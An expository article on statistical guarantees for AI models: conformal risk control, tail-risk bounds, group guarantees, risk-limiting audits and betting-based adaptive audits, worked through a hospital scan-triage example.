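The rule that Hulsman and colleagues used for lung nodules comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It works for any loss that never exceeds some maximum *B* and never rises on any case as the threshold becomes more cautious, which for the scan model means flagging more scans. The hospital picks the least cautious threshold λ at which the average calibration loss $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ satisfies

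$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

If no threshold qualifies, it uses the most cautious setting and flags everything.

For example, if there are 99 urgent scans, each miss has a loss of 1, and the limit α is 5%, then the left side is (*k* + 1)/100 for *k* misses. The rule therefore allows at most four misses.

This works because the 99 calibration scans and the next urgent scan are exchangeable, which means that the next scan is equally likely to be any of the 100. Someone who knew the model's score for all 100 could choose the least cautious threshold that misses at most five, and the next scan would be among the misses at most 5% of the time. The hospital hasn't seen the next scan, so it counts that scan as a miss and allows at most four among the other 99. Its threshold is therefore at least as cautious as the one chosen with all 100 scores. More caution never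 adds misses, so the 5% limit still holds.

The rule isn't wasteful, either. If no two scans get the same score, the average miss rate in this example is exactly 5%. For general losses that vary smoothly enough, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at most 2*B*/(*n* + 1) below the limit. They tested the method on four tasks, with 1,000 random splits of the data for each:

| Task | What the loss measures | Calibration cases | Limit | Mean loss | Standard deviation across splits |
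|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining polyps in gut images | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Share of objects missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classifying photographs in a hierarchy | Distance from the right category | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering factual questions | Mismatch with the best reference answer | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

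The mean losses are very close to the limits. But with that much spread, a mean just under the limit implies that the loss exceeded it in many of the splits, probably more than 40% of them for the polyps.

### An average guarantee and a confident one

The hospital will calibrate once and keep using the threshold it chooses. If it finds four misses in 99 scans, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the miss rate is 9.0% at 95% confidence. Over many calibration samples, the true miss rate at the chosen threshold would average 5%, but it would exceed 5% in about 44% of samples and 9% in one sample out of twenty. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) describes the same problem for prediction intervals.

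The appropriate guarantee depends on who relies on it. A vendor whose thousand customers each calibrate separately can fairly promise an average of 5% across them, but a single hospital would want a bound likely to hold for its own threshold.

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) describes two methods that provide that second kind of bound. Both start from an upper confidence bound on the expected loss at each threshold, but they differ in how they account for testing many thresholds.

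Risk-controlling prediction sets assume that the loss falls as the threshold becomes more cautious. The hospital starts at the most cautious threshold, relaxes it step by step, and stops before the upper bound on the miss rate first exceeds 5%. With 99 urgent scans and the Clopper–Pearson bound, it can accept one miss instead of four. The average miss rate would then be about 2%, but the added confidence would come with more false alarms.

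Learn Then Test works even when the loss rises and falls as the threshold changes. For each candidate threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, and keeps the threshold only if it rejects that hypothesis. Testing more thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck, so the method applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error probability among the tests. With 100 thresholds, each test gets 0.05% instead of 5%, and even a threshold with no misses needs 149 urgent scans to pass rather than 59.

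High-confidence bounds and guarantees in expectation are easy to confuse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) attributes a high-confidence bound to conformal risk control, but Angelopoulos and colleagues state that their guarantee holds in expectation. A buyer should ask which kind a vendor means.

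### Losses that rise with caution

The hospital's loss from earlier, 1 for a missed bleed and 0.02 for a false alarm, violates the rule's main condition. A more cautious threshold cuts misses but adds false alarms, so past some point the loss goes up.

Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can then fail almost completely. Imagine a hundred thresholds that are all too risky, with calibration results that vary independently from one to the next. One of them may well look safe by luck, and the rule would pick it. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, calculate how much this can cost. With *m* candidate thresholds and independent cases, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most

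$$D=B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m)}{2n}}+\frac{B}{2\sqrt{2n\ln(2m)}},$$

provided that the setting used when no threshold qualifies is itself within the limit. For 100 thresholds and a maximum loss of 1, *D* is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases and 0.018 with 10,000. To guarantee an average loss of at most 0.05, the hospital could aim for 0.032 with the larger sample. With the smaller one, it could guarantee nothing, since the correction is bigger than the limit.

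Aldirawi and colleagues tried this on object detection, with 2,500 calibration photographs, 200 thresholds, and a loss that penalized both missed objects and long lists of detections. The uncorrected rule exceeded the limit of 0.33 in about 48% of 3,000 random splits and returned 5.1 detections per photograph. The corrected rule exceeded it in about 1% of splits and returned 8.7 detections. An older method, which replaces each loss with the worst loss at any more cautious threshold, exceeded it in about 2% of splits but returned 12.6 detections.

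This is a good practical result, though the theorem probably doesn't cover it. With those numbers, the corrected rule's target loss is about 0.29, and the exact guarantee requires the fallback setting's loss to be no higher than that. The fallback's measured loss was about 0.32.

### Bounding the whole distribution of losses

None of these methods would separate model A from model B, because all of them control an average. Snell and colleagues instead bound the entire distribution of losses, and then calculate whichever tail measure the auditor wants:

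1. Sort the calibration losses from smallest to largest.
2. For each loss in the list, calculate a lower limit on the share of future cases that will do no worse. This limit depends only on the loss's position in the list and the number of cases. It doesn't depend on how the losses are distributed.
3. Construct the most pessimistic distribution that fits all those limits, with any unaccounted-for cases placed at the highest possible loss.
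4. Read off the mean, the value at risk or the CVaR of that distribution.

With 95% confidence, all the limits hold at the same time, so they also cover every measure the auditor calculates from them. The auditor can therefore switch from the mean to the worst 10% after seeing the results, which would normally invalidate a bound. Snell and colleagues suggest the method for cases where an outside auditor may change the reporting requirements.

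The bounds on the tail are much looser than those on the mean. Snell and colleagues calibrated a photograph-labelling model on 500 images and tested it on 1,500. The loss was the average of the share of objects missed and the share of wrong labels included. The best 95% bound on the mean loss was 0.055, and the actual mean was 0.048. For the worst 10% of images, the best bound was 0.419 and the actual average was 0.207. A bound for the same images based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is weak in the tails, was 0.971, which is almost uninformative. In the experiments where Snell and colleagues counted failures, the true loss exceeded the bound in at most 0.5% of trials, although the method permitted 5%.

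Some of this looseness is unavoidable. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) observes that the events that determine CVaR are the rarest in the data. Suppose the hospital tests 59 urgent scans, finds no delays, and knows that no delay can exceed ten hours. By the zero-failure bound, up to 5% of scans could wait ten hours, so the 95% confidence bound on the average delay for the worst 5% of scans is ten hours. The hospital would need about 600 scans without a delay to lower that bound to one hour.

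Choosing a threshold to limit the worst losses also worsens average performance. On Reddit comments labelled with emotions, Snell and colleagues could guarantee a mean loss of at most 0.147 and a worst-10% average of at most 0.700 when they chose the threshold for the mean. When they chose it for the worst losses, the guarantees were 0.241 and 0.570. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse the worst errors are, which the loss function must specify.

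### Tighter tail bounds

Angelopoulos and colleagues had left open whether their simpler guarantee, which holds on average over calibration samples, could cover CVaR. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Risk Training* that it can. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula defines CVaR as the minimum of an expression over all values of *t*, so an upper limit on the expression at any one value of *t* is also an upper limit on CVaR. They fix *t* before looking at the calibration data, which makes the expression the average of a new loss. This loss still falls as the threshold becomes more cautious, so conformal risk control applies.

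But the new loss has a much larger maximum. For the worst 5%, with *t* = 0 and delays capped at ten hours, it can reach 200 hours. To guarantee that the worst-5% average is at most one hour, the hospital needs at least 199 urgent scans, even if none is delayed. It needs only nine scans to guarantee the same limit on the plain average.

Yeh and colleagues also include the calibration step in the model's training. They use half of each training batch to set the threshold and the other half to measure performance at that threshold, then adjust the model accordingly. On polyp images, calibrating an ordinary model to miss only 1% of polyp pixels raised its false-positive rate to as high as 80%. Including calibration in training cut false positives by 23% to 42%, depending on the limit set for misses, while still controlling misses.

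Their second test covered a battery operator that trades electricity and wants to limit its worst losses. Performance on the trading objective improved by 7.2% to 22.6%, and without the special training the actual tail losses were about two thirds to four fifths of the limit. But the method requires a true maximum loss, and Yeh and colleagues took theirs from the training and validation data. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, point out that the largest loss in the calibration sample isn't enough for guarantees of this type. The battery result is encouraging evidence about performance, but its guarantee holds only if no future loss exceeds the assumed maximum.

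*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies tail bounds to language models. Its method estimates the tail directly from weighted averages of the sorted losses, known as L-statistics, and adds a correction. The theory behind the correction is exact only as the sample size approaches infinity. Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, tested the method with 200 calibration cases and a required confidence of 90%. On each of three tasks, the method kept the average loss over the worst 20% of cases within the limit in only about 84% of trials. This is evidence against using the method with small samples, but it doesn't show how the method performs on a chatbot's answers, because the tasks were outlining polyps, labelling photographs and recognizing emotions in text.

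Shi and colleagues propose an exact alternative. The 200 sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into 201 bins. If future cases come independently from the same source as the calibration cases, every way of distributing a batch of them among the bins is equally likely, whatever the model or the losses. The method draws many arrangements at random, treats each future case as if it had the highest loss in its bin, and computes the CVaR of each arrangement. The bound is the value that the CVaR stays at or below in 90% of the arrangements.

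With a limit of 0.4 on the worst-20% average and test batches of 500, the method stayed within the limit in 92.5% to 95.9% of trials. On photographs, the actual tail loss was on average 0.08 away from the limit, against 0.325 for the best version of Snell and colleagues' approach. Their more cautious approach kept the tail loss under 0.1 by listing 6.8 labels per photograph instead of 3.3.

The comparison makes the new method look slightly better than it is, because the method bounds the losses in one batch of 500 future cases, whereas Snell and colleagues bound the whole distribution. Still, a hospital that reads about 500 urgent scans a year might well prefer a guarantee about next year's scans.

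### What a guarantee can promise one patient

A patient can learn little about their own risk from a 5% miss rate over all patients. The model could miss 1% of large bleeds and 30% of small, shallow ones and still meet the overall limit.

Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each scan, so that the model flags any urgent scan with probability at least 95%, whatever the scan looks like. No method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data and still be informative. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) presents the result for numerical predictions and credits earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman. If a method's intervals contain the right answer with the promised probability for every individual, under every possible distribution, their average length must be infinite for almost every individual, except those whose inputs have a positive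 probability of recurring exactly.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states a version that applies to any kind of answer. Such a method must include every possible answer, for every input, with at least the promised probability. The hospital's model would have to include "urgent" among its answers at least 95% of the time for any scan, even one of a healthy brain, so it would flag at least 95% of all scans.

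This is because the calibration sample contains nobody exactly like this patient. Imagine a second world just like ours, except that scans almost identical to hers are always urgent. Such scans are so rare that a calibration sample from either world would almost certainly contain none, so the hospital could not tell which world it was in. A method whose guarantee holds in both worlds has to flag her scan. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives the same impossibility from the theory of statistical tests.

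The theorem does not rule out guarantees that rest on assumptions. For example, the hospital could assume that similar scans have similar miss rates and estimate the rate for this patient's scan from scans like it. This may be sensible, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption, which the calibration data may not be able to confirm.

### Guarantees for stated groups

Without such assumptions, the hospital can still make a weaker promise. It can list groups in advance, such as patients over 80 or scans from the older machine, and guarantee a miss rate for each. Aldirawi and Guo prove that if the groups don't overlap, running conformal risk control separately in each one gives an exact guarantee per group, again on average over calibration samples.

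A risk-sensitive audit can also group cases by their correct answer and set a different error limit for each group. The hospital could allow misses on 5% of small bleeds and 1% of large ones. It doesn't know which kind a new scan shows, so it would apply a separate threshold to each possible finding and flag the scan if any urgent finding passes its threshold.

The rule can be satisfied only if a group has at least *B*/α − 1 calibration cases, which is 19 urgent scans for a 5% limit. With fewer, the model has to flag everyone in the group. Aldirawi and Guo prove that any fixed rule has this limitation if it uses only the group's own data and is valid for every exchangeable distribution. Suppose a group has nine calibration scans and the model handles all of them correctly. There might still be one bad case among the ten scans that include the next patient's, and the probability that it is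 hers is one in ten. This exceeds the 5% limit, so the rule must apply maximum caution even after nine correct results. Using data from other groups can get around this, but only by assuming that the groups are alike in some way.

A hospital that wants 95% confidence needs more scans, and more again if the confidence has to cover all its groups together. With no misses in the sample and a Bonferroni correction, the smallest usable numbers are:

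| Guarantee | Urgent scans per group, 5% limit | Urgent scans per group, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| On average over calibration samples | 19 | 99 |
| At 95% confidence, one group | 59 | 299 |
| At 95% confidence, ten groups together | 104 | 528 |

Even 19 urgent scans can be hard to collect. If a group makes up 1% of patients and urgent scans are as rare as bleeds were in Stockholm, the hospital would have to collect about 42,000 emergency head scans to find 19 urgent ones from that group, more than ten times as many scans as in the Stockholm study. When a group has only slightly more than the minimum, the guarantee is also stricter than the hospital asked for. A group with 30 urgent scans can have no misses in calibration, because one miss would give 2/31, or 6.5%, which is above the 5% limit. Its average miss rate would then be about 3.2% rather than 5%, but the group would have more false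 alarms.

Real groups overlap, since one patient can be over 80, take blood thinners and go through the older scanner. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 1,024 combinations, most of which would have far too few urgent scans for calibration. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate each original group separately and combine the results, flagging a scan if it meets the threshold for any of the patient's groups. Every listed group keeps its guarantee, but the combined rule tends to flag more scans than necessary. Calibrating the combined rule directly can reduce these extra flags. In their experiments, which included scores from a model for diabetic eye disease, neither approach was always better. Neither guarantees performance for patients over 80 who also take blood thinners, unless the hospital lists that combination as its own group.

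Salem and colleagues found that guaranteeing error rates for each group can make language models answer fewer questions. They let three small models decline multiple-choice questions when their confidence was low, and set a limit on the error rate among the questions answered. With a single threshold, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of question groups shifted moderately. With separate thresholds by group and difficulty, two of the models had no violations in 500 trials on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, the models either declined every question or, in one case, still slightly exceeded the limit for one group. The version they tested also reuses calibration data, so its proven error probability could be up to 34 percentage points higher than the nominal one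 on their smallest sample, though the average difference was below one point.

CVaR offers some protection to groups that nobody thought to list. Snell and colleagues, citing Williamson and Menon, note that it can be read as the worst average loss for any subgroup of a given size. If the average loss over the worst 5% of cases is within a limit, so is the average for every group that makes up at least 5% of cases. Because all the misses could fall on one such group, ensuring that none has a miss rate above 5% requires an overall miss rate of at most 0.25%. Showing that at 95% confidence takes 1,197 urgent scans without a miss. Groups smaller than 5% would remain unprotected, and an auditor would have to search for the ones that the model serves badly.

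## Audits that choose their cases as they go

Most of the tests described so far assume that the auditor decides beforehand how many cases to check and draws them at random. In practice, auditors often look at the first results, follow up on whatever seems weak, and stop when they are convinced or out of money. Election officials have a way to stop early without weakening their guarantee, and statisticians have extended it to audits that also choose cases based on earlier results.

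### Risk-limiting audits

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check an announced election result against randomly drawn paper ballots. They keep drawing until the evidence is strong enough to confirm the winner, and if it never is, they count every ballot by hand. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) describes a two-part guarantee. If the announced winner won, the audit always confirms the result. If not, the audit has at most a fixed probability α, called the risk limit, of confirming it anyway, and otherwise it ends in a full count that corrects the error.

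In a two-candidate election, officials score a ballot for Alice as 1, a ballot for Bob as 0 and an invalid ballot as ½. Alice won exactly when the average over all ballots is above ½, so officials look for evidence against the hypothesis that the average is ½ or less. The number of ballots they need to check depends mostly on the margin. At a 5% risk limit, a standard test needs about 420 ballots on average to confirm a winner with 56% of the vote, and about 60,000 to confirm one with 50.5%.

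Texas began its first mandatory statewide election audit in November 2026. One of the audited races was a Senate race won by 12 percentage points. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to select the ballots. A critic objected that "a dice roll is not an audit," but the dice are essential because a small sample would be no evidence about the rest of the ballots if officials could pick it themselves.

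Auditors can also concentrate on whatever could change the verdict. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) presents a method for testing whether a party won enough seats to govern, which can be true even if some seats were reported incorrectly. Some versions of the method learn to spend less effort on seats the party probably lost.

*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) applies risk-limiting audits to choosing the best of several AI agents on a fixed set of tasks. Each agent first attempts every task for a limited number of steps. Runs that finish keep their results, and the rest count as failures until completed, so an agent's score can only rise. The auditor then completes a random selection of the unfinished runs, favouring those that could change the ranking most. In the main tests, this took 54% to 87% fewer full runs at a 5% risk limit, though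 the reduction was as low as 6.6% when the initial runs were shorter. The method doesn't recheck results already counted as final. When 2% of those results were wrong, the method's error rate was 31.5%, but randomly checking 150 of them cut it to zero.

The hospital's scan model has no equivalent of the full count, because radiologists could recheck every scan from last year and still not know next year's miss rate. If the evidence stays inconclusive, the hospital's only safe option is to withhold the guarantee.

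### Checking more where more is at stake

Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, adapt the election method to company accounts. Ballots all count equally, but a misstated million-dollar sale matters more than a misstated hundred-dollar one. Transaction *i* makes up a share π(*i*) of the total reported value, and an unknown fraction *f*(*i*) of the transaction's value is misstated. The auditor aims to estimate the misstated fraction of the total, Σπ(*i*)*f*(*i*), to within a set accuracy at a set confidence.

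To be completely certain, the auditor would have to start with the largest transaction and work down until the unchecked ones no longer mattered. Accepting a small chance of error allows a much earlier stop. The auditor draws transactions at random, without repeats, with probabilities *q*(*i*) proportional to their value. Each result then enters the calculation as

$$Z=f(i)\,\frac{\pi(i)}{q(i)}.$$

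Dividing by the probability of selection cancels out the preference for large transactions, so *Z* equals, on average, the misstated share among the transactions not yet checked.

The same method suits a risk-sensitive audit. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 scans, and 50 of them carry half the possible harm. If the auditor samples in proportion to harm, about half the checks go to those 50 until they start to run out. If every scan were equally likely to be chosen, only one check in 20 would go to them.

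Suppose the model fails on 20% of those 50 scans and 2% of the rest. About 11% of the auditor's checks will find a failure. That figure correctly estimates the share of the possible harm that the model would cause, but the model fails on only 2.9% of all scans. To estimate the failure rate across all scans, the auditor must count each failure among the 50 as 0.1 of a failure and each failure among the rest as 1.9.

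In this example, sampling by harm needs about a tenth as many checks as equal-chance sampling to estimate the harm equally precisely, but almost 30% more to estimate the plain failure rate. The auditor should therefore know which figure the guarantee will state before choosing how to sample. The simulations by Shekhar and colleagues are consistent with this example. Sampling by value helped most when a few transactions were much larger than the rest, and made little difference when large ones were common.

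Ideally, the auditor would sample in proportion to value times misstatement, π(*i*)*f*(*i*), which would eliminate sampling error. Nobody knows *f* beforehand, but an AI system may be able to predict it. If the predictions are reliably close, the auditor can use them to guide the sampling. If their quality is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues use them as a correction that shrinks towards zero when the predictions prove uninformative. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a similar approach to labelling data, in which language models score every case and people check a selection that depends on earlier results.

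An accountant's ledger lists the value of each transaction before the audit, but nobody at the hospital knows how dangerous a bleed is until someone reads the scan. The auditor would have to guess the danger, for example from the patient's symptoms or a second model. A poor guess doesn't bias the result as long as every scan has a known chance of selection above zero, but it can require many extra checks.

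### Repeated looks and testing by betting

A standard test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim if the auditor runs it once. Repeating the test as results come in gives the auditor more chances to be wrong, so the probability of rejecting a true claim at least once rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests and about 19% with ten. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that an auditor who keeps testing forever is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

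In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) ran repeated tests on credit, census and insurance data. Their method treats the test as a series of bets. Tests that weren't corrected for repeated looks occasionally detected unfair models faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. The auditor can restore the guarantee on false alarms by allowing a smaller chance of error at each look, for example 2.5% at the first, 1.25% at the second, and so on. Tests corrected this way typically took longer than the betting method to detect an unfair model.

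Suppose a vendor claims that the scan model misses at most 10% of urgent scans in any sizeable group of patients. A sceptic who thinks the rate is 20% starts with a stake of 1 and bets all of it on each scan. The odds would be fair if the miss rate were exactly 10%. Each miss therefore multiplies the stake by 0.2/0.1, or 2, and each catch multiplies it by 0.8/0.9, or 0.889. At a 10% miss rate, the average multiplier is

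$$0.1\times 2+0.9\times 0.889=1.$$

At a lower miss rate it is below 1. If the claim is true, the sceptic can't expect to make money, whichever group the next scan comes from and whenever the betting stops.

A running total with this property is an e-process. It starts at 1, never goes below zero, and has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping point if the claim is true. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the total ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the claim is true. For example, suppose the sceptic stops when the total reaches 20. If this happened more than 5% of the time under a true claim, the expected total on stopping would be more than 5% of 20, or 1, and the bets would not have been fair.

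Here is how the stake could grow over eight scans:

| Scan | Result | Stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Miss | 2.00 |
| 2 | Catch | 1.78 |
| 3 | Miss | 3.56 |
| 4 | Miss | 7.11 |
| 5 | Catch | 6.32 |
| 6 | Miss | 12.64 |
| 7 | Catch | 11.24 |
| 8 | Miss | 22.47 |

After five misses and three catches, the stake exceeds 20, so the auditor can reject the vendor's claim at the 5% level and stop. With one more catch before the last miss, the stake would have been 19.98, too low to reject the claim.

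This freedom to stop means the auditor needs more evidence to reject the claim. If the auditor had committed to exactly eight scans beforehand, three misses would have been enough.

The choice of bet also matters. A bet on a 20% miss rate typically reaches the threshold of 20 after about a dozen scans if the true rate is 50%, and after roughly 70 if it is 20%. With this bet, the stake tends to grow only when the true rate is above about 14.5%. At 12%, it tends to shrink even though the vendor's claim is false, so failing to reach 20 is not evidence that the claim is true.

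### One audit, two hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues use betting to search for failures in groups that nobody listed beforehand. They define a failure mode as a group that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and on which average performance is below a threshold *q*. For the hospital, ε might be 5% of urgent scans and *q* a catch rate of 90%. At each step *t*, the auditor uses everything learned so far to choose a group *S*ₜ of at least that size, randomly draws a case from it, and has someone establish the right answer.

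The auditor may choose the group but not the individual scans. Every model gets some cases wrong, and a collection of those cases wouldn't show that any sizeable group has a high miss rate.

The audit tests two null hypotheses, which are claims that stand until the evidence rejects them. Writing *V*(*S*) for average performance on group *S*, they are

$$\text{model's null: } V(S)\ge q \text{ for every group } S \text{ with a share of at least } \epsilon,$$

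$$\text{auditor's null: } V(S_t)<q \text{ for every } t\ge m.$$

The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means that the system has failed the audit. The eight scans in the table could be enough to reject it even if each came from a different group, because the hypothesis covers every group. The auditor would then know that a failure mode exists, but not necessarily which group it is.

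The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor has a strategy that finds a failure mode within a limit of *m* cases and then keeps drawing from failing groups. Rejecting it means the system has passed this auditor's test. The two nulls can't both be true, so the auditor can test each at the 5% level without splitting the 5% between them.

But both nulls can be false. The model may have a failure mode that the auditor never settles on, in which case a pass and a fail would each correctly reject a null. Zhou and colleagues prove that the nulls become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit, provided the auditor's strategy is asymptotically consistent. It is consistent if, whenever a failure mode exists, performance on the chosen groups eventually falls below *q* and stays there. One such strategy is to sample at random while training a second model to learn where the first fails.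 The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes, so a hospital can't use it to work out whether 40 scans or 4,000 would be enough.

They also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before case *m*. Two audits can have identical results up to case *m* − 1, after which the auditor finds a failure mode and stays on it in the first audit but never does in the second. A test that uses only the earlier cases has the same chance of passing either system. It must pass the first system at most 5% of the time, so it can't pass the second more often than that either.

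The bets towards a pass therefore start at case *m*. If the hospital sets *m* at 40 and bets that the catch rate is 95% rather than 90%, each catch multiplies the stake by 1.056 and each miss halves it. The earliest possible pass then comes at case 95, after 56 catches in a row. A bet on 100% would need only 29 catches, the same number as the zero-failure bound, but a single miss would reduce the stake to zero.

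Zhou and colleagues compare four ways to bet against the model's null:

| Statistic | How it places its bets |
|---|---|
| LR (likelihood ratio) | Bets on one fixed failure rate throughout, as in the example above |
| LR-UI (with universal inference) | Updates the failure rate it bets on, using earlier results |
| SR-LR (with the Shiryaev–Roberts method) | Divides the stake among fixed-rate bets that start at different cases |
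| SR-LR-UI | Divides the stake in the same way and also updates the rate |

The first two also work for the auditor's null, starting from case *m*. Updating the rate helps when the sceptic has guessed it badly, and dividing the stake helps when the auditor needs time to find the weak spot. If the first 20 scans are all catches, the fixed bet on 20% has shrunk to less than 0.1, and a later run of misses must make up that loss before it counts as evidence. A bet that starts at scan 21 avoids this loss but has only part of the original stake.

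### Results on science questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Zhou and colleagues simulated a system's right and wrong answers, with accuracy of at least 85% in biology and physics. They set accuracy in chemistry at 25–40% for a large failure, 50–75% for a medium one, 60–77% for a small one, or 92–96% for a system without a failure mode. The accuracy threshold was 85%. Each audit could check up to 250 questions and could declare a pass from the 40th onwards. The researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

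The adaptive auditor had no information about subjects or levels, and trained small neural networks to predict, from a question's text, whether the system would get it right. It then concentrated on questions where the prediction was poor. Of the four statistics, SR-LR-UI detected failures most often. An auditor that already knew the failure's location needed only about 15 to 25 questions. When there was no failure mode, no method falsely reported one, and the system usually passed. Changing the 40-question budget to 10 or 70 made little difference.

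These failures weren't rare, though, since chemistry made up 42% of the questions, far above the 5% minimum. In the large-failure setting, even a perfect score in biology and physics would have left overall accuracy at 75% or less, so the problem would have shown up in an ordinary average too. The auditor also picked the question with the lowest predicted accuracy instead of drawing at random from a group. This was harmless in the simulation, where accuracy depended only on subject and level, but on a real system it could break the rule against hand-picking.

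The second experiment is more persuasive. Zhou and colleagues audited a language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The pipeline's output matched the experts' annotations 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% by category. The pipeline was worst at identifying high-priority patients. The overall rate would pass a threshold of 83%, but 11 of the 28 categories fell below it.

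SR-LR-UI again detected the failure most often, and it needed fewer checks than every method except one that was given the weak categories at the start. Although the auditor had no such information, it sampled weak categories much more than strong ones (the rank correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

Each category makes up 3.6% of the comparisons, so no single category can count as a failure mode when the minimum share, ε, is 5%. The high-priority category can count only when combined with cases from other categories. If the hospital cares about that category by itself, it has to lower ε or test the category separately.

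### What a pass from a weak auditor is worth

Zhou and colleagues also tried auditors that didn't adapt. One sampled evenly across known groups, and another followed a model of likely failures trained beforehand on 30 questions. In the GPQA simulations, both frequently passed systems that had a failure mode. The statistics were still correct, because a pass means only that the auditor found no failure mode. Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake a weak auditor's pass for evidence that the system is robust.

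A poor search makes a pass more likely, which seriously limits the use of such audits for guarantees. It also requires less testing. In the simulations without a failure mode, the better auditors needed substantially more cases to declare a pass because they kept finding harder groups to test. A vendor who chooses the auditor therefore has a reason to prefer a weak one.

The hospital could measure an auditor's strength by making a copy of the scan model worse on a known group and recording how often the auditor notices. If sound models nearly always pass, and real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, then a pass from an auditor that catches 90% of planted failures cuts the odds of a failure mode by a factor of ten. With an auditor that catches only 20%, a pass cuts the odds by a factor of 1.25. Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work, but without that measurement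 a patient would learn very little from a certificate that reported a pass.

A hospital that doesn't want to rely on the auditor's skill can go back to random sampling and set the overall limit low enough to protect every group of at least 5%. For a 10% limit in each group, that takes 598 urgent scans without a miss. The adaptive audit in the earlier example could end in a pass after 95 scans, but that would not rule out a failure mode the auditor had overlooked.

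Adaptive search is much better suited to failing a system than to passing it. A rejection of the model's null hypothesis is valid no matter how weak the auditor is, as long as the groups are large enough and the draws within them are random.

### Fairness audits with fewer queries

If the auditor already knows which groups to compare, betting is enough without the search. Chugg and colleagues take one prediction from each of two groups at a time and multiply the stake by 1 + λ(*Y*₀ − *Y*₁), where the two *Y*s are the model's outputs and the auditor sets λ before seeing them. With λ at 0.5, the stake grows by half if the model flags a man's urgent scan and misses a woman's. The opposite result halves it, and two equal results leave it unchanged. If the model flags urgent scans equally often in both groups, the stake does not grow on average.

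The number of pairs needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples it. On the three datasets, betting almost always detected unfairness sooner than the repeated standard tests at the same false-alarm rate. The auditor can also correct for data that over-represent some people and keep the test running on live data. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) develops a related test for auditors who see only part of a model's output and want to allow a small difference between groups.

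Active fairness auditing instead saves effort by choosing which questions to ask the model. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) estimate the gap between two groups in how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. They train two small stand-in models that both reproduce the audited model's answers so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the audited model on the texts where the stand-ins disagree most, and repeats the process until the two gaps are close together.

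They compared this with stratified sampling, which draws at random within each group:

| Audited system | Permitted error | Queries with active choice | Queries with stratified sampling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 | 41 |
| Hate-speech detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 | 5.1 |
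| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing professions from biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 | 1.4 |

The largest saving comes from a detector that Hartmann and colleagues had deliberately made unfair, with a gap of about 0.14. The fivefold saving on a commercial model is probably a better guide to ordinary audits. The last row is a very weak test, because the true gap was between about 0.02 and 0.045 and an auditor who guessed zero without making any queries would have been within 0.05.

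The method doesn't provide a confidence level either. Its upper and lower limits hold only if the stand-ins can imitate the audited model well enough, and the query counts come from comparing each estimate with a true gap that a real auditor wouldn't know. It also requires correct labels for the whole pool of about 50,000 texts, which is reasonable when queries are expensive and labels already exist. For the hospital, running the model on another scan costs little but a radiologist's time costs a lot, so Zhou and colleagues' method fits better because it economizes on labels.

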